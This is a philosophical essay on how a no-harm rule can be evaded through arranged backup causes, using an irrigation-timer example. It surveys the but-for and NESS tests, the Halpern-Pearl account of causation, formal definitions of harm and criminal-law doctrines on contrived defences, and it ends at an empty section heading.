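# Applying a No-Harm Rule to Whole Plans and Policies Instead of Final Acts

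## How an agent can arrange an excuse for doing harm

A no-harm rule is a moral constraint that forbids an agent to cause harm, even when doing so would produce more good overall. Under such a rule, a water engineer may not dry out one farmer's field to irrigate two others. *Some Acts Really Harm*, an article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, opens with two familiar precursors of this idea, the Hippocratic "First, do no harm" and John Stuart Mill's principle that a community may use power against one of its members only to prevent harm to others.

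A no-harm rule needs a test of when an act causes harm. The usual starting point, in both law and philosophy, is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the act. If the test looks at one act at a time, an agent can get around the rule. She first sets up a backup cause that would bring about the same harm, then does the harmful act herself. When someone complains, she can correctly say that the harm would have happened without her act.

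One proposed answer is to apply the rule to the whole plan that included the final act, or to the policy that produced the plan. A backup that the agent arranged could then no longer excuse what she did next. Moral philosophers, criminal law theorists, decision theorists and computer scientists who study planning have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly without referring to one another's work.

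### The but-for test

Lawyers call the simple test the but-for test. Under this test, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the act. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to change one thing at a time and check whether the result is different. Anything that makes a difference in this way is a but-for cause.

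An event can have many but-for causes. The court's example is a collision between a driver who ran a red light and a driver who failed to signal a turn. The cars would not have collided if either driver had avoided the mistake, so both mistakes were causes, and neither driver can escape responsibility by blaming the other. The court therefore called the standard sweeping, but it is sweeping only where each factor was necessary for the result, because if each was enough by itself, none of them is a but-for cause.

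### Two causes, each of them enough

Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, sets out the standard vocabulary for this situation. Redundant causation occurs when two or more events take place and each would have brought about the effect without the others. Overdetermination is the symmetrical kind, in which the events stand on a par. Two vandals throw rocks, the rocks strike a window at the same instant, and either rock would have broken it. Preemption is the lopsided kind, in which one event does the causing and the other is only a backup. If one vandal's rock arrives a second early, it breaks the window and the late rock sails through an empty frame. (Some writers use "overdetermination" for the whole family, preemption included. Here it has only the narrow sense.)

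In the case of the two simultaneous rocks, the window would still have broken if either vandal had not thrown. Under the but-for test, then, neither throw was a cause, although nothing else touched the window. A defender of the test can say at most that the two throws caused the damage together.

Schaffer rejects this and argues that each throw was itself a cause. He argues partly from responsibility, doubting that a judge would be swayed by a vandal who pleaded "I didn't do it" on the ground that the other rock would have done the same damage. This argument relies on an intuition that not everyone has shared. Louis Loeb, whom Schaffer discusses, thought it unclear whether either of two assassins who strike together kills the victim. Schaffer also points out that this uncertainty would not absolve either assassin.

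### The irrigation case

Ada controls the valve on a pipe that waters a farmer's field. At time 1 she fits the valve with a timer that will shut it at time 3. At time 2 she shuts it by hand. The field dries out and the crop dies. The timer is perfectly reliable, nobody else touches the valve, and a few more hours of water would not have saved the crop. So the crop dies whether Ada shuts the valve by hand or leaves it to the timer.

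| Timer set at time 1 | Valve shut by hand at time 2 | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | dies (the actual course of events) |
| yes | no | dies |
| no | yes | dies |
| no | no | lives |

Given that Ada had set the timer at time 1, closing the valve by hand at time 2 made no difference, because the timer would have shut it at time 3 and the crop would still have died. Setting the timer made no difference either, given that she closed the valve by hand, which would have killed the crop without the timer. If she had done neither, the crop would have lived.

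The problem comes from the instruction to change one thing at a time. If any one of Ada's acts is changed, the crop still dies. It would have taken two changes to save it. A judge who considers each act separately will therefore conclude that none of them caused the crop's death, even though Ada was the only person who had anything to do with it.

Strictly, this is preemption, not overdetermination. The closing by hand stopped the water, so the timer had no effect at time 3. Most people would therefore readily name the closing by hand as the cause. The but-for test can't capture that difference, because its result depends only on whether the crop would have died, not on how.

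The argument about time 1 rests on the assumption that Ada would have shut the valve by hand even if she had never set the timer. If she dared to do so only because the timer gave her an excuse, then without it she would not have closed the valve by hand, the crop would have lived, and setting the timer would count as a but-for cause after all. The case is harder if she would have gone ahead regardless. The timer then makes no difference to the farmer's loss, yet because of it, closing the valve by hand passes the test when it would otherwise have been a plain breach of the no-harm rule.

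### Harm as being worse off

Looking directly at harm instead of at causes does not show that Ada does harm if we use the leading theory of harm, because that theory relies on the same comparison. On this theory, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a more exact version: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The "closest possible world" is the course of events that lacks the event but is otherwise most like the actual one.

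Theories of this type remain the dominant accounts of harm, according to *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), a notice from the London School of Economics about a new paper by its doctoral student Adam Wingårdh. Wingårdh objects that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. This objection doesn't apply to the irrigation case, where the table gives a stipulated outcome for every alternative, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who tried to make the comparison on a real farm.

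Preemption is an older objection to the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The account implies that the heart attack did not harm Batman, since he would have died anyway. Bradley thinks this is wrong because the cannonball seems irrelevant to whether the heart attack was harmful.

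Hanna defends the account by separating two senses of harm. An event is pro tanto harmful if it is harmful in some respect, and overall harmful if its harms outweigh its benefits. Life-saving surgery is pro tanto harmful because it cuts the patient open, but it is overall beneficial. On Hanna's view, the heart attack was pro tanto harmful to Batman because it belongs to a group of events that together cost him his future, but it was not overall harmful unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have. This reply has some plausibility, as Bradley concedes. If Batman knew that one or the other would kill him within the minute, he would have little reason to care which, apart from the pain.

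But this reply helps the farmer very little, because it only lets him say that closing the valve was harmful in some respect. A no-harm rule that forbade everything harmful in some respect would also forbid the surgery, and one that forbade only overall harm would permit what Ada did.

Bradley presses the objection with a more violent example from Alastair Norcross. Bobby Knight flies into a rage at a philosopher named Phil and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and if he had not used what he learned there, he would have torn Phil limb from limb. Phil is better off choked than dismembered, so on the counterfactual comparative account the choking *benefited* him. Bradley comments that an agent could then turn his attacks into benefits merely by becoming the sort of lunatic who would otherwise do much worse. This is close to Ada's trick, because the agent supplies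 the alternative that makes his own act look good.

Hanna concedes this example, provided that Knight acts freely. Choking Phil and dismembering him are both ways of hurting Phil, and Knight could have refrained from both. So Hanna revises the account for free acts to compare what happened with the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform any act of that type. In that world nobody touches Phil, so the choking counts as overall harmful. But where the backup is another person's free act, Hanna thinks that the original account was right and that the first act did no overall harm.

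Ada doesn't quite fit either description. Knight's backup is his own next choice, which is still open to him when he reaches for Phil's throat, whereas Ada's backup at time 2 is a machine that is already running. If she can still switch it off, she resembles Knight. If she cannot, nothing she could do at time 2 would save the crop, and Hanna's reasoning may support her excuse, because he accepts that the choking is a benefit if Knight has lost control and cannot prevent the dismemberment any other way. But it would be odd if Ada could improve her excuse by making sure the timer had no off switch.

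### Arranged and found backups

In a variant of the story, Ada sets no timer, but a rival of the farmer is on his way to shut the valve at time 3. Ada has never met the rival, and she shuts the valve by hand at time 2. The table is the same except that "rival on his way" replaces "timer set", and the but-for test gives the same result. We can call the timer an *arranged* redundancy, because the agent put the backup in place, and the rival a *found* one.

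Found redundancy does not obviously excuse Ada either. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott 2015) repeats Matthew Hanser's case of a criminal who hires thugs to break a shopkeeper's legs. When the thugs arrive, a loan shark is already doing so. For the loan shark, the thugs were a found backup, yet people typically say that he harmed the shopkeeper.

Yet people do not judge all cases of this kind the same way. In another of Northcott's examples, a hotel guest returns an unused coupon for a free drink, the receptionist gives it to a new arrival, and the drink makes the new arrival ill. If the guest had kept the coupon, the receptionist would have handed over one of many others. Most people say the guest did not harm the new arrival. Northcott observes that the structure is identical (one event preempts another, and the harm follows either way) and concludes that judgements about preemption are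 unstable and depend heavily on how someone frames the case. So the feeling that Ada's excuse is wrong may not be enough to refute her.

But the timer and the rival differ in more than framing. If Ada were not in the story at all, the farmer would still lose his crop to the rival, but he would keep it in the version with the timer. Unless Ada could have stopped the rival, no choice of hers would have saved the field. The timer limits her choices only because she built it. Before that, she could have left the crop alive by doing nothing at any point.

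An agent who has to wait for a rival to turn up will seldom have an excuse when she wants one. But if she can make her own backup, she needs only a timer to have an excuse whenever she likes, so the constraint does little to restrict her. Criminal lawyers worry about a similar manoeuvre called the contrived defence, in which a defendant creates the conditions for her own justification or excuse.

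The line between arranged and found backups is not always sharp. Ada might tell the rival where the valve is, or pick this farmer because she has heard that he has a rival. One person can also arrange a backup that another person finds. In a firing squad, the officer who gives the order has arranged for several soldiers to fire together, so that none of them can stop the execution by refusing and nobody can say whose bullet killed. Each soldier finds the other rifles already there. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, call the firing squad the standard case in which overdetermination serves to dilute responsibility.

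### Acts, plans and policies

So far the test has covered only single acts, such as setting the timer or closing the valve. A plan is a sequence of acts, possibly conditional on events, that one agent carries out to achieve an end. Ada's plan is to set the timer at time 1 and close the valve by hand at time 2, to kill the crop and have an excuse ready. A policy is a rule that gives an act for every situation the agent might face, including those that never arise.

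Sarmiento and colleagues, who are computer scientists, formally define the distinction. In their model, a plan *P* assigns a set of acts *P*(*t*) to each time *t*, while a policy π assigns a set of acts π(*S*, *t*) to each combination of a state of the world *S* and a time *t*. They need policies because questions about causes often depend on what would have happened if events had gone differently, which a plan alone does not settle. They derive a policy from a plan by letting π(*S*, *t*) be the acts in *P*(*t*) whose preconditions hold in *S*.

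Under the recipe, Ada shuts the valve at time 2 if it is open. If the farmer has removed the valve, she does nothing, because there is nothing to shut. If the timer has fallen off overnight, she still shuts the valve, because she can do so without the timer.

A more timid Ada might have a policy of shutting the valve by hand at time 2 only if the timer is running. On the day, the timer is running, so both Adas do the same things in the same order, and an observer could not tell them apart by their acts. They differ in what they would have done at time 2 without a timer, and whether setting the timer is a but-for cause depends on that difference.

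### Three possible repairs

Someone who wants to keep the no-harm rule and reject Ada's excuse can intervene at different points in the story.

Someone who wants to keep applying the rule to the final act can give up the but-for test. Ada, not the timer, shut the valve, so a better account of causation should count her act as the cause of the crop's death, even with the timer as a backup. Philosophers and computer scientists have built formal accounts of actual causation with cases like this in mind.

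She can instead look at time 1 and hold Ada responsible for arranging the backup. On this approach, whether or not closing the valve has an excuse when taken by itself, Ada is responsible for setting the timer, and perhaps for setting it in order to have the excuse.

Instead of testing each act separately, she can ask whether the crop would have lived if Ada had carried out no part of the plan. In the irrigation case, testing the whole plan changes the table's entries for both the timer and the hand. If the plan is too narrow to test, for example because what matters is what Ada would have done if something had gone differently, she can ask the same question about Ada's policy.

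## Testing the final act with a better account of causation

One way to defeat Ada's excuse is to replace the but-for test with one that depends on how the crop died. The no-harm rule could then prohibit the act of closing the valve, regardless of what Ada was planning at time 1.

### The NESS test

In cases with more than one sufficient cause, lawyers can use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") instead of the but-for test. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright later worked it out in much greater detail. As the computer scientist Joseph Halpern restates it in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), an event *A* caused *B* if some set of events that all actually occurred is sufficient for *B* with *A* in it and insufficient without *A*.

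The two vandals' rocks strike the window at the same instant. A set containing only the first throw and the fact that the window stood in the rock's path is enough for the window to break. Without the throw, the remaining fact is not enough. The second throw can't make up the difference because it isn't in the set. The first throw was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second.

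For Ada's final act, the set might contain three facts: she shut the valve at time 2, nobody reopened it, and the crop needed water. Together they are enough for the crop to die, and the last two are not enough without the first. Shutting the valve therefore caused the crop's death, whether or not a timer was running.

Unfortunately, the timer also seems to pass the test. Once Ada had set a perfectly reliable timer on a pipe that the crop depended on, the crop was guaranteed to die, and without the timer the remaining facts would not have guaranteed it. This hardly matters for Ada, since she did both things. But in the version with the rival, his setting out for the field would count as a cause of the crop's death, even though he arrived too late to bring it about.

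Halpern blames the word "sufficient", which the test leaves undefined. In a poisoning example, he agrees that it is critical whether the victim, Pamela, was still alive when the poison took effect, but he doesn't see how this fact helps under the most obvious readings of the word. His earlier proposal, in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), was that a set of events is sufficient if fixing those events in a formal causal model guarantees the effect. This definition is more precise, but it still counts setting the timer as sufficient for the crop's death.

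Sander Beckers uses a narrower notion in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). For direct causation, the set must be sufficient under a causal law for the effect. In the irrigation case, the law for the crop is that it dies if Ada's hand or the timer stops the water. Her hand stopped it, and the timer never did. The timer's stopping the water therefore cannot belong to a set of actual events, so the timer has no link to the dead crop.

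### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Judea Pearl approach the problem by repairing the but-for test. They use causal models, which consist of variables and equations that determine the value of each variable from the values of others. To find out what would have happened, one sets a variable to a new value, ignores its usual equation, and recalculates the rest. The irrigation case needs four variables, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

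- *T*: Ada sets the timer at time 1.
- *H*: Ada shuts the valve by hand at time 2.
- *F*: the timer stops the water at time 3. This happens if *T* = 1 and *H* = 0.
- *D*: the crop dies. This happens if *H* = 1 or *F* = 1.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern 2024) sets out the current version of the definition, which has three conditions. AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both happened. AC2 requires an alternative to the cause with which the effect would not have happened, but in checking this we may hold any other variables at their actual values. AC3 requires that the cause have no superfluous parts. If we hold nothing fixed, AC2 is the but-for test.

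| Change | Held at its actual value | Does the timer stop the water? | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the actual course of events) | nothing | no | dies |
| Ada leaves the valve alone | nothing | yes | dies |
| Ada leaves the valve alone | the timer does not stop the water | no | lives |
| Ada never sets the timer | nothing | no | dies |

The second row of the table is Ada's excuse. The third row shows why it fails. If we hold fixed the fact that the timer did not stop the water, the crop dies if she closes the valve and survives if she doesn't, so closing the valve was a cause. Setting the timer was not a cause, because in the last row Ada still closes the valve and the crop dies whichever facts we hold fixed. Setting the timer can't be part of a joint cause either, because closing the valve is a cause without it and AC3 excludes unnecessary parts.

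*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises the definition beyond causal models and summarises it simply: *A* is a cause of *B* if *A* is a but-for cause of *B* conditional on some appropriate fact *C*. Here *C* is the fact that the timer never stopped the water.

The third row is admittedly strange. The timer is running and the valve is open, yet the water keeps flowing past time 3, which a perfectly reliable timer would never allow. The row isolates what Ada's hand contributed by keeping to the historical fact that the timer contributed nothing. It is not a prediction of what would have happened if she had held back.

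The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose someone leaves out *F* and says only that the crop dies if *T* = 1 or *H* = 1. There is then no idle timer to hold fixed, because the model records only that Ada set the timer. Closing the valve no longer passes AC2 by itself, and the smallest cause is the two acts together. That may be a good verdict, but it is no longer about the final act. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute the choice of variables, but argue that they cannot do so until someone writes down the causal structure.

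According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Halpern and Pearl's proposals remain the most influential account of actual causation, but no single definition has won general agreement, and some researchers now argue for several notions of cause instead of one.

### A definition of harm with a default

Causing something is not yet harming someone. To get from one to the other, Beckers and colleagues give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for the person affected, and add a default utility with which to compare the actual outcome. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

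- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- H2: the act, rather than some alternative act, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" is used in the Halpern-Pearl sense. The double "rather than" makes the causation contrastive, so every claim of harm specifies an alternative act and an alternative outcome. The act *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the same alternative act would not actually have led to a worse outcome (H3). We test H3 by holding nothing fixed and letting all the backups run.

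Let a living crop have utility 1 for the farmer and a dead one 0, and let the default be 1. The crop died, so H1 holds. H2 holds by the third row of the table, with "leaves the valve alone" as the alternative act and a living crop as the better outcome. Ada therefore harmed the farmer. H3 depends on what would actually have happened if she had left the valve alone. The timer would have killed the crop, which is no worse than what happened, so H3 holds and the harm is strict. Under this definition, an equally bad backup does not excuse Ada, regardless of who arranged it.

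H3 matters when the backup is worse. In Beckers and colleagues' leading example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, but the collision is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though less severely than the collision would have. If the only alternative is to do nothing, this is harm but not strict harm, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

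Suppose Ada instead builds a timer that floods the field with brine if the valve is open at time 3, which kills the crop and ruins the soil. The farmer gets 1 for a healthy field, 0.5 for a dead crop on good soil, and 0 for a dead crop on ruined soil. Ada shuts the valve at time 2, and the crop dies but the soil stays good. By H1 and H2 she has harmed the farmer. But if she had left the valve open, the farmer would have ended up with 0 instead of 0.5, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. By making the timer more destructive, Ada can again use it as an excuse.

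Beckers and colleagues point out that whenever an act harms without strictly harming, the alternative would have been strictly harmful. So leaving the valve alone would strictly harm the farmer. A rule against strict harm would then require Ada to kill the crop by hand. A rule against all harm would forbid both of her options at time 2.

Ada loses this excuse if she can switch the timer off, because the definition lets us compare her act with any option in the model. Shutting the valve rather than disarming the timer is a strict harm. The same reasoning counts Bobby Knight's act as a harm, because he could have left Phil alone. Beckers and colleagues reach this result in a similar case, in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. But Ada still has her excuse if the timer has no off switch, an odd result that Hanna's view shares.

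The car example has the same feature. Beckers and colleagues suppose that the manufacturer restricted the system to two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third action, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle who is right. Although the manufacturer did not put the stationary car on the highway, it did design the system without the third action, and its defence relies on that design.

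### Which default?

Under H1, Ada could also argue that at time 2, with the timer running, the farmer could expect nothing better than a dead crop. If that makes the default 0, the actual outcome is not below it, and she harmed nobody.

The definition includes a default to distinguish harming from failing to benefit. If Batman keeps some golf clubs that he had thought of giving to Robin, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but Batman hasn't harmed him, because the default is that Robin gets no clubs. If Robin is Batman's caddy and has received a set at the start of every season, the default is plausibly that he gets one, and Batman harms him by keeping the clubs. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues think that a customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They offer no general method for choosing the default,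 and regard the room for disagreement as an advantage.

Ada can draw on their examples. For Batman's heart attack, they set the default at his being alive, even though the cannonball is already on its way. In another example, Veronica pulls the drowning Betty out of a river and breaks Betty's arm, and they consider it "quite defensible" to take drowning as the default, given Betty's situation. An approaching disaster therefore lowers the default for Betty but not for Batman. The farmer with a timer on his valve could be treated like either case.

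A sensible reply is that Ada may not lower the farmer's default by creating the danger herself. Veronica didn't put Betty in the river. That seems right, but the principle comes from outside the definition, and it concerns what Ada did at time 1. (One could also fix the default as of a moment before she set the timer, which raises the general question of baselines for a sequence of acts.)

### Counterfactual harm

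Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action instead of a default utility. They take what actually happened to the person and ask how much better off the person would have been under the default action:

harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

When the outcome under the default is uncertain, they average over the possible outcomes, given what is known about the actual case. Taking the maximum with zero prevents benefits to some people from cancelling out harms to others.

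They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas treatment 2 kills a fifth of the patients who would have recovered without it, which is 10% of all patients. With no treatment as the default action, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

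This is a real improvement on comparing survival rates, but it does nothing against the timer. Let the default action be to leave the valve alone. The timer then kills the crop, so the farmer's utility is 0 under the default and 0 in fact, and Ada's harm is zero. (When Richens and colleagues extend the measure to sequences of treatments, they compare each step with the default for the state that earlier steps have produced, so a running timer would form part of the baseline.)

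Recent papers still use comparisons of this kind. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm as how much worse an individual's outcome is under one action than under another. By this definition, neither of Ada's actions counts as harm once the timer is running, because neither leads to a worse outcome than the other. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) discusses both the counterfactual and the causal accounts of harm, but its formula for causal harm starts from cases in which a baseline decision led to a harmless outcome. If the baseline decision is to leave the valve alone, there are no such cases once Ada has set the timer.

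*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) raises a different objection, that ranking more than two options by counterfactual harm can lead in a circle. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient, for whom three treatments rank, from best to worst, 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Then treatment 1 leaves fewer patients worse off than treatment 2 does, treatment 2 fewer than treatment 3, and treatment 3 fewer than treatment 1. This can't happen with one farmer and known outcomes, so it doesn't affect the verdict on Ada. It would be a problem for a water authority that tried to choose the irrigation schedule, out of several, that harms the fewest farmers.

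### Switching off the second thief

Richens and colleagues have a second version of their measure for cases where a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In their example, a thief, Alice, steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before another thief, Eve, would have. Bob's utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. He would have lost them either way, so Alice's harm is zero on the basic measure.

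The path-specific version includes only the effects that travel along chosen causal paths. Alice's act affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by making Eve's robbery pointless. Richens and colleagues block the indirect path by comparing what happened with a case in which Alice does not rob Bob, but Eve behaves as she actually did and robs nobody. Bob keeps his clubs in that case, so the harm of Alice's robbery comes out as 1.

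The same method works on the timer. If we block the path from Ada's hand to the timer, the timer stays idle, as it actually was, and the crop survives in the comparison, so Ada's direct harm to the farmer is 1. This is the same calculation as in the third row of the earlier table. Beckers and colleagues observe that choosing the right paths can imitate AC2.

But someone has to choose which causal paths to block. Richens and colleagues show this with two cases that share one causal model. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to give him a painless death. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the robbery but not in the shooting, so they block the path through Eve for the robbery and leave it open for the shooting. Their reason is that Alice shot Bob because of what Eve would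 otherwise have done.

Ada's excuse fails on that reasoning, since she didn't shut the valve to spare the farmer a shutdown by timer. But the repair was supposed to work without asking what she was trying to do, and the choice of path now depends on why the agent acted. The brine timer also makes this criterion seem unsafe, because by time 2 Ada might sincerely want to save the soil and shut the valve for that reason.

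Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that every study of a treatment effect also has to specify a comparison treatment, and sometimes the paths of interest, because these are not part of any definition of "treatment effect". They consider "Did Alice harm Bob?" ambiguous until these are specified.

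The two groups have had a similar exchange about the default action. In the conference version of their paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) objected that on this measure the default action never does harm, although a doctor who does what is morally preferable may still cause a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answered that no action is more harmful than itself, and that the prescription can always be compared with no treatment instead. In the 2024 version, Beckers and colleagues asked instead what makes one default legitimate and another not, if the default can vary from query to query. Ada could exploit this gap too: if standard procedure supplies the default action, she can write a procedure that tells her to shut the valve at time 2, and her measured harm will be zero.

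*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) continues work on the path-based approach with a framework for partial identification, which puts bounds on quantities that data cannot fix exactly. Even with better estimates, someone would still have to decide which paths to count.

### The same verdict for the timer and the rival

If the rival replaces the timer, *F* means that the rival stops the water. The Halpern-Pearl calculation does not change, and Ada strictly harms the farmer in both versions. Many people would welcome this, because they say that the loan shark harmed the shopkeeper and would presumably say that Ada harmed the farmer in the rival version. If every backup were equally bad, a defender of the no-harm rule might be satisfied with this result.

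Treating the two cases alike is harder to defend when the backup would do more harm than Ada's act. Suppose the *rival* is coming to flood the field with brine, but will go home if he finds the valve shut. Ada has no other way to stop him, so she shuts it and saves the soil. She does harm but not strict harm, and it seems right to let her plead that she prevented something worse. With the brine timer, the amounts of harm are the same and she can make the same plea, even though she created the danger from which she claims to have protected the farmer.

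Richens and colleagues do make one suggestion that would separate the timer from the rival. To find out how harmful an act is in itself, they say, one should leave out paths that run through the actions of other agents. But this separates them the wrong way round. The rival is an agent, so his path drops out and Ada has done harm. The timer is a machine that nobody operates at time 3, so its path stays in and Ada keeps her excuse. (They offer this as advice for one kind of question, not as a general rule.)

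A rule that ignored all backups would also condemn too many people. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction was an actual cause of the death and, under this rule, harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues find that conclusion absurd, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. They conclude that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

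Beckers and colleagues admit that cases with the same causal structure can call for different verdicts, and mention that one might add normative considerations to the account of causation. They also insist that "harm" in their sense is morally neutral. A forest fire can harm people, and a person can cause harm without being to blame. This makes the officer's case much less troubling, but it also means that a no-harm rule cannot simply forbid everything that counts as harm on their definition. It would also need an account of which harms are excusable.

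The officer's natural excuse is that nothing he could have done would have saved the soldier. At time 2, Ada can truthfully say the same about the crop if her timer has no off switch. But only the officer can say that this was already true before he did anything.

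## Holding the agent responsible for arranging the backup

When Ada set the timer at time 1, the crop was alive and nothing threatened it. So we might hold her responsible for setting the timer, whatever we decide about her act at time 2. Criminal lawyers have worked out this approach in the most detail, because defendants sometimes arrange their own defences.

### Free in the cause

German criminal lawyers call the problem *actio libera in causa*, an act that is free in its cause. In the standard example, a man who plans to commit a crime deliberately gets so drunk that he is no longer responsible for his actions when he commits it. He was still responsible when he started drinking. Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, add a man who has himself hypnotised so that he will murder his wife in a trance, and a burglar who has himself shot from a cannon through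 a jeweller's window.

These are all excuses, but lawyers apply the idea to justifications too. Robinson (1985) explains in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* that an excused act does net harm, but we can't fairly blame the person for it because of some condition such as insanity or coercion. A justified act does more good than harm. A man who goads his enemy into attacking him, so that he can kill the enemy in self-defence, claims a justification. So does a man who starts a forest fire to give himself a reason to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak.

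Ada's claim is of neither kind. She doesn't say that she wasn't responsible for shutting the valve, or that shutting it prevented something worse. She says that it made no difference. In everyday speech that is an excuse, but in court it would be a denial that the prosecution had proved an element of the offence, namely causation. (If her timer would have flooded the field with brine, she has a justification as well, because by shutting the valve she saved the soil.)

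Dimock's draft paper *Actio libera in causa and Intoxication* applies the Latin doctrine more narrowly, only to conduct that is literally involuntary. People who act under duress or in self-defence may have no real choice, but their conduct is not involuntary in that sense. Ada is sober at time 2 and nobody is threatening her, so on this reading the doctrine doesn't apply to her. But at time 1 she created the fact that she relies on at time 2, and the lawyers' arguments are mostly about that.

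### The Model Penal Code

American statutes tend to deal with the problem one defence at a time. The Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962 that many states have borrowed from, has these rules for people who helped to create their own defence:

| Defence | What the person did earlier | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | provoked the attack in the same encounter, in order to cause death or serious injury | may not use deadly force |
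| Duress | recklessly got into a situation where coercion was likely | loses the defence entirely |
| Duress | did so negligently | loses it only for offences that require no more than negligence |
| Necessity (choosing the lesser evil) | recklessly or negligently brought about the situation | loses it only for offences that require no more than that degree of fault |

Robinson finds this badly inconsistent. The rule on necessity covers people who were reckless or negligent, but does not mention people who acted on purpose. Read literally, it lets a court convict a careless camper of a negligent offence for burning a firebreak, while an arsonist who started the forest fire as a pretext keeps his defence. It is also unclear what the camper must have been negligent about. If a spark from his defective muffler started the fire, it could be the muffler, the spark, the forest fire, the danger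 to the town, or the eventual need to burn somebody's field.

Some state laws were cruder still when Robinson wrote. Colorado denied the necessity defence to any defendant whose conduct had given rise to the situation, even if that conduct was innocent. Several states denied self-defence to anyone who had "provoked" the attack, even if he hadn't meant to. Read literally, these laws would deny self-defence to a man whose choice of house paint enraged his neighbour into attacking him.

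None of the rules in the table affects Ada's main claim, because she needs no defence if her act caused no harm. With the brine timer she would plead necessity, and the literal reading would not bar that plea because she created the danger on purpose.

### Responsibility at the earlier time

Robinson would let the defendant keep his defence for the later act and punish him for the earlier one. Suppose a man starts a forest fire to burn his enemy's farm, and the fire then threatens a town. Burning the farm as a firebreak is now a good thing, whoever started the fire. If the law took away the man's justification, he would have less reason to save the town, and the farm's owner could lawfully stop him from doing so. Two people might even burn the same field together, one justified and the other not. So Robinson treats burning the farm as justified, but would convict the man of intentionally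 destroying it, because he started the forest fire with that aim. The man would be just as guilty if somebody else lit the firebreak.

This also makes the punishment fit the person's earlier state of mind. If the man who started the fire knew only that he was putting the farm at risk, he is guilty of destroying it recklessly. In *Fain v. Commonwealth*, a Kentucky case from 1879, a man went to sleep with a weapon in the public room of a hotel and killed someone. He claimed that a sleep disorder made him violent when woken. The court thought that such a man would deserve some punishment but knew of no law that provided any. Robinson would convict him of reckless homicide for going to sleep there.

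The Model Penal Code can also be too lenient. If a man kills someone while too drunk to be aware of the risk, the Code treats him as reckless, which makes the killing manslaughter. Robinson imagines a husband who knows that he beats his wife uncontrollably after drinking, decides to kill her, and gets drunk at a bar to make sure that he does. He is a murderer if he is judged by his intention when he went to the bar.

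Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law whom Finkelstein and Katz quote, states the principle in more sweeping terms. The court may search the whole history of the universe for a voluntary act that caused the harm and that the defendant did in a guilty state of mind. If it finds one, he is liable on the face of it, whatever his condition later. Finkelstein and Katz call this the traditional solution and describe it as denying the defendant his defence. That description doesn't quite fit Robinson's view, in which the arsonist keeps the defence for burning the farm but has none for starting the fire.

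Larry Alexander, another legal theorist, sees no theoretical problem here. He thinks we should ask how culpable the person was at each time. Someone can be culpable at the earlier time and blameless at the later one, and his later blamelessness doesn't change his earlier culpability. Alexander also thinks the outcome doesn't affect culpability, so a failed attempt to kill is as bad as a successful one. This makes Ada's case easy. At time 1 she wanted the farmer's crop dead and set a device to kill it, and it hardly matters whether the device or her hand did the killing.

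But a no-harm rule forbids causing harm, so being culpable isn't enough to break it. To say that Ada broke it at time 1, we need some connection between her setting the timer and the crop's death.

### Objections to blaming the earlier act

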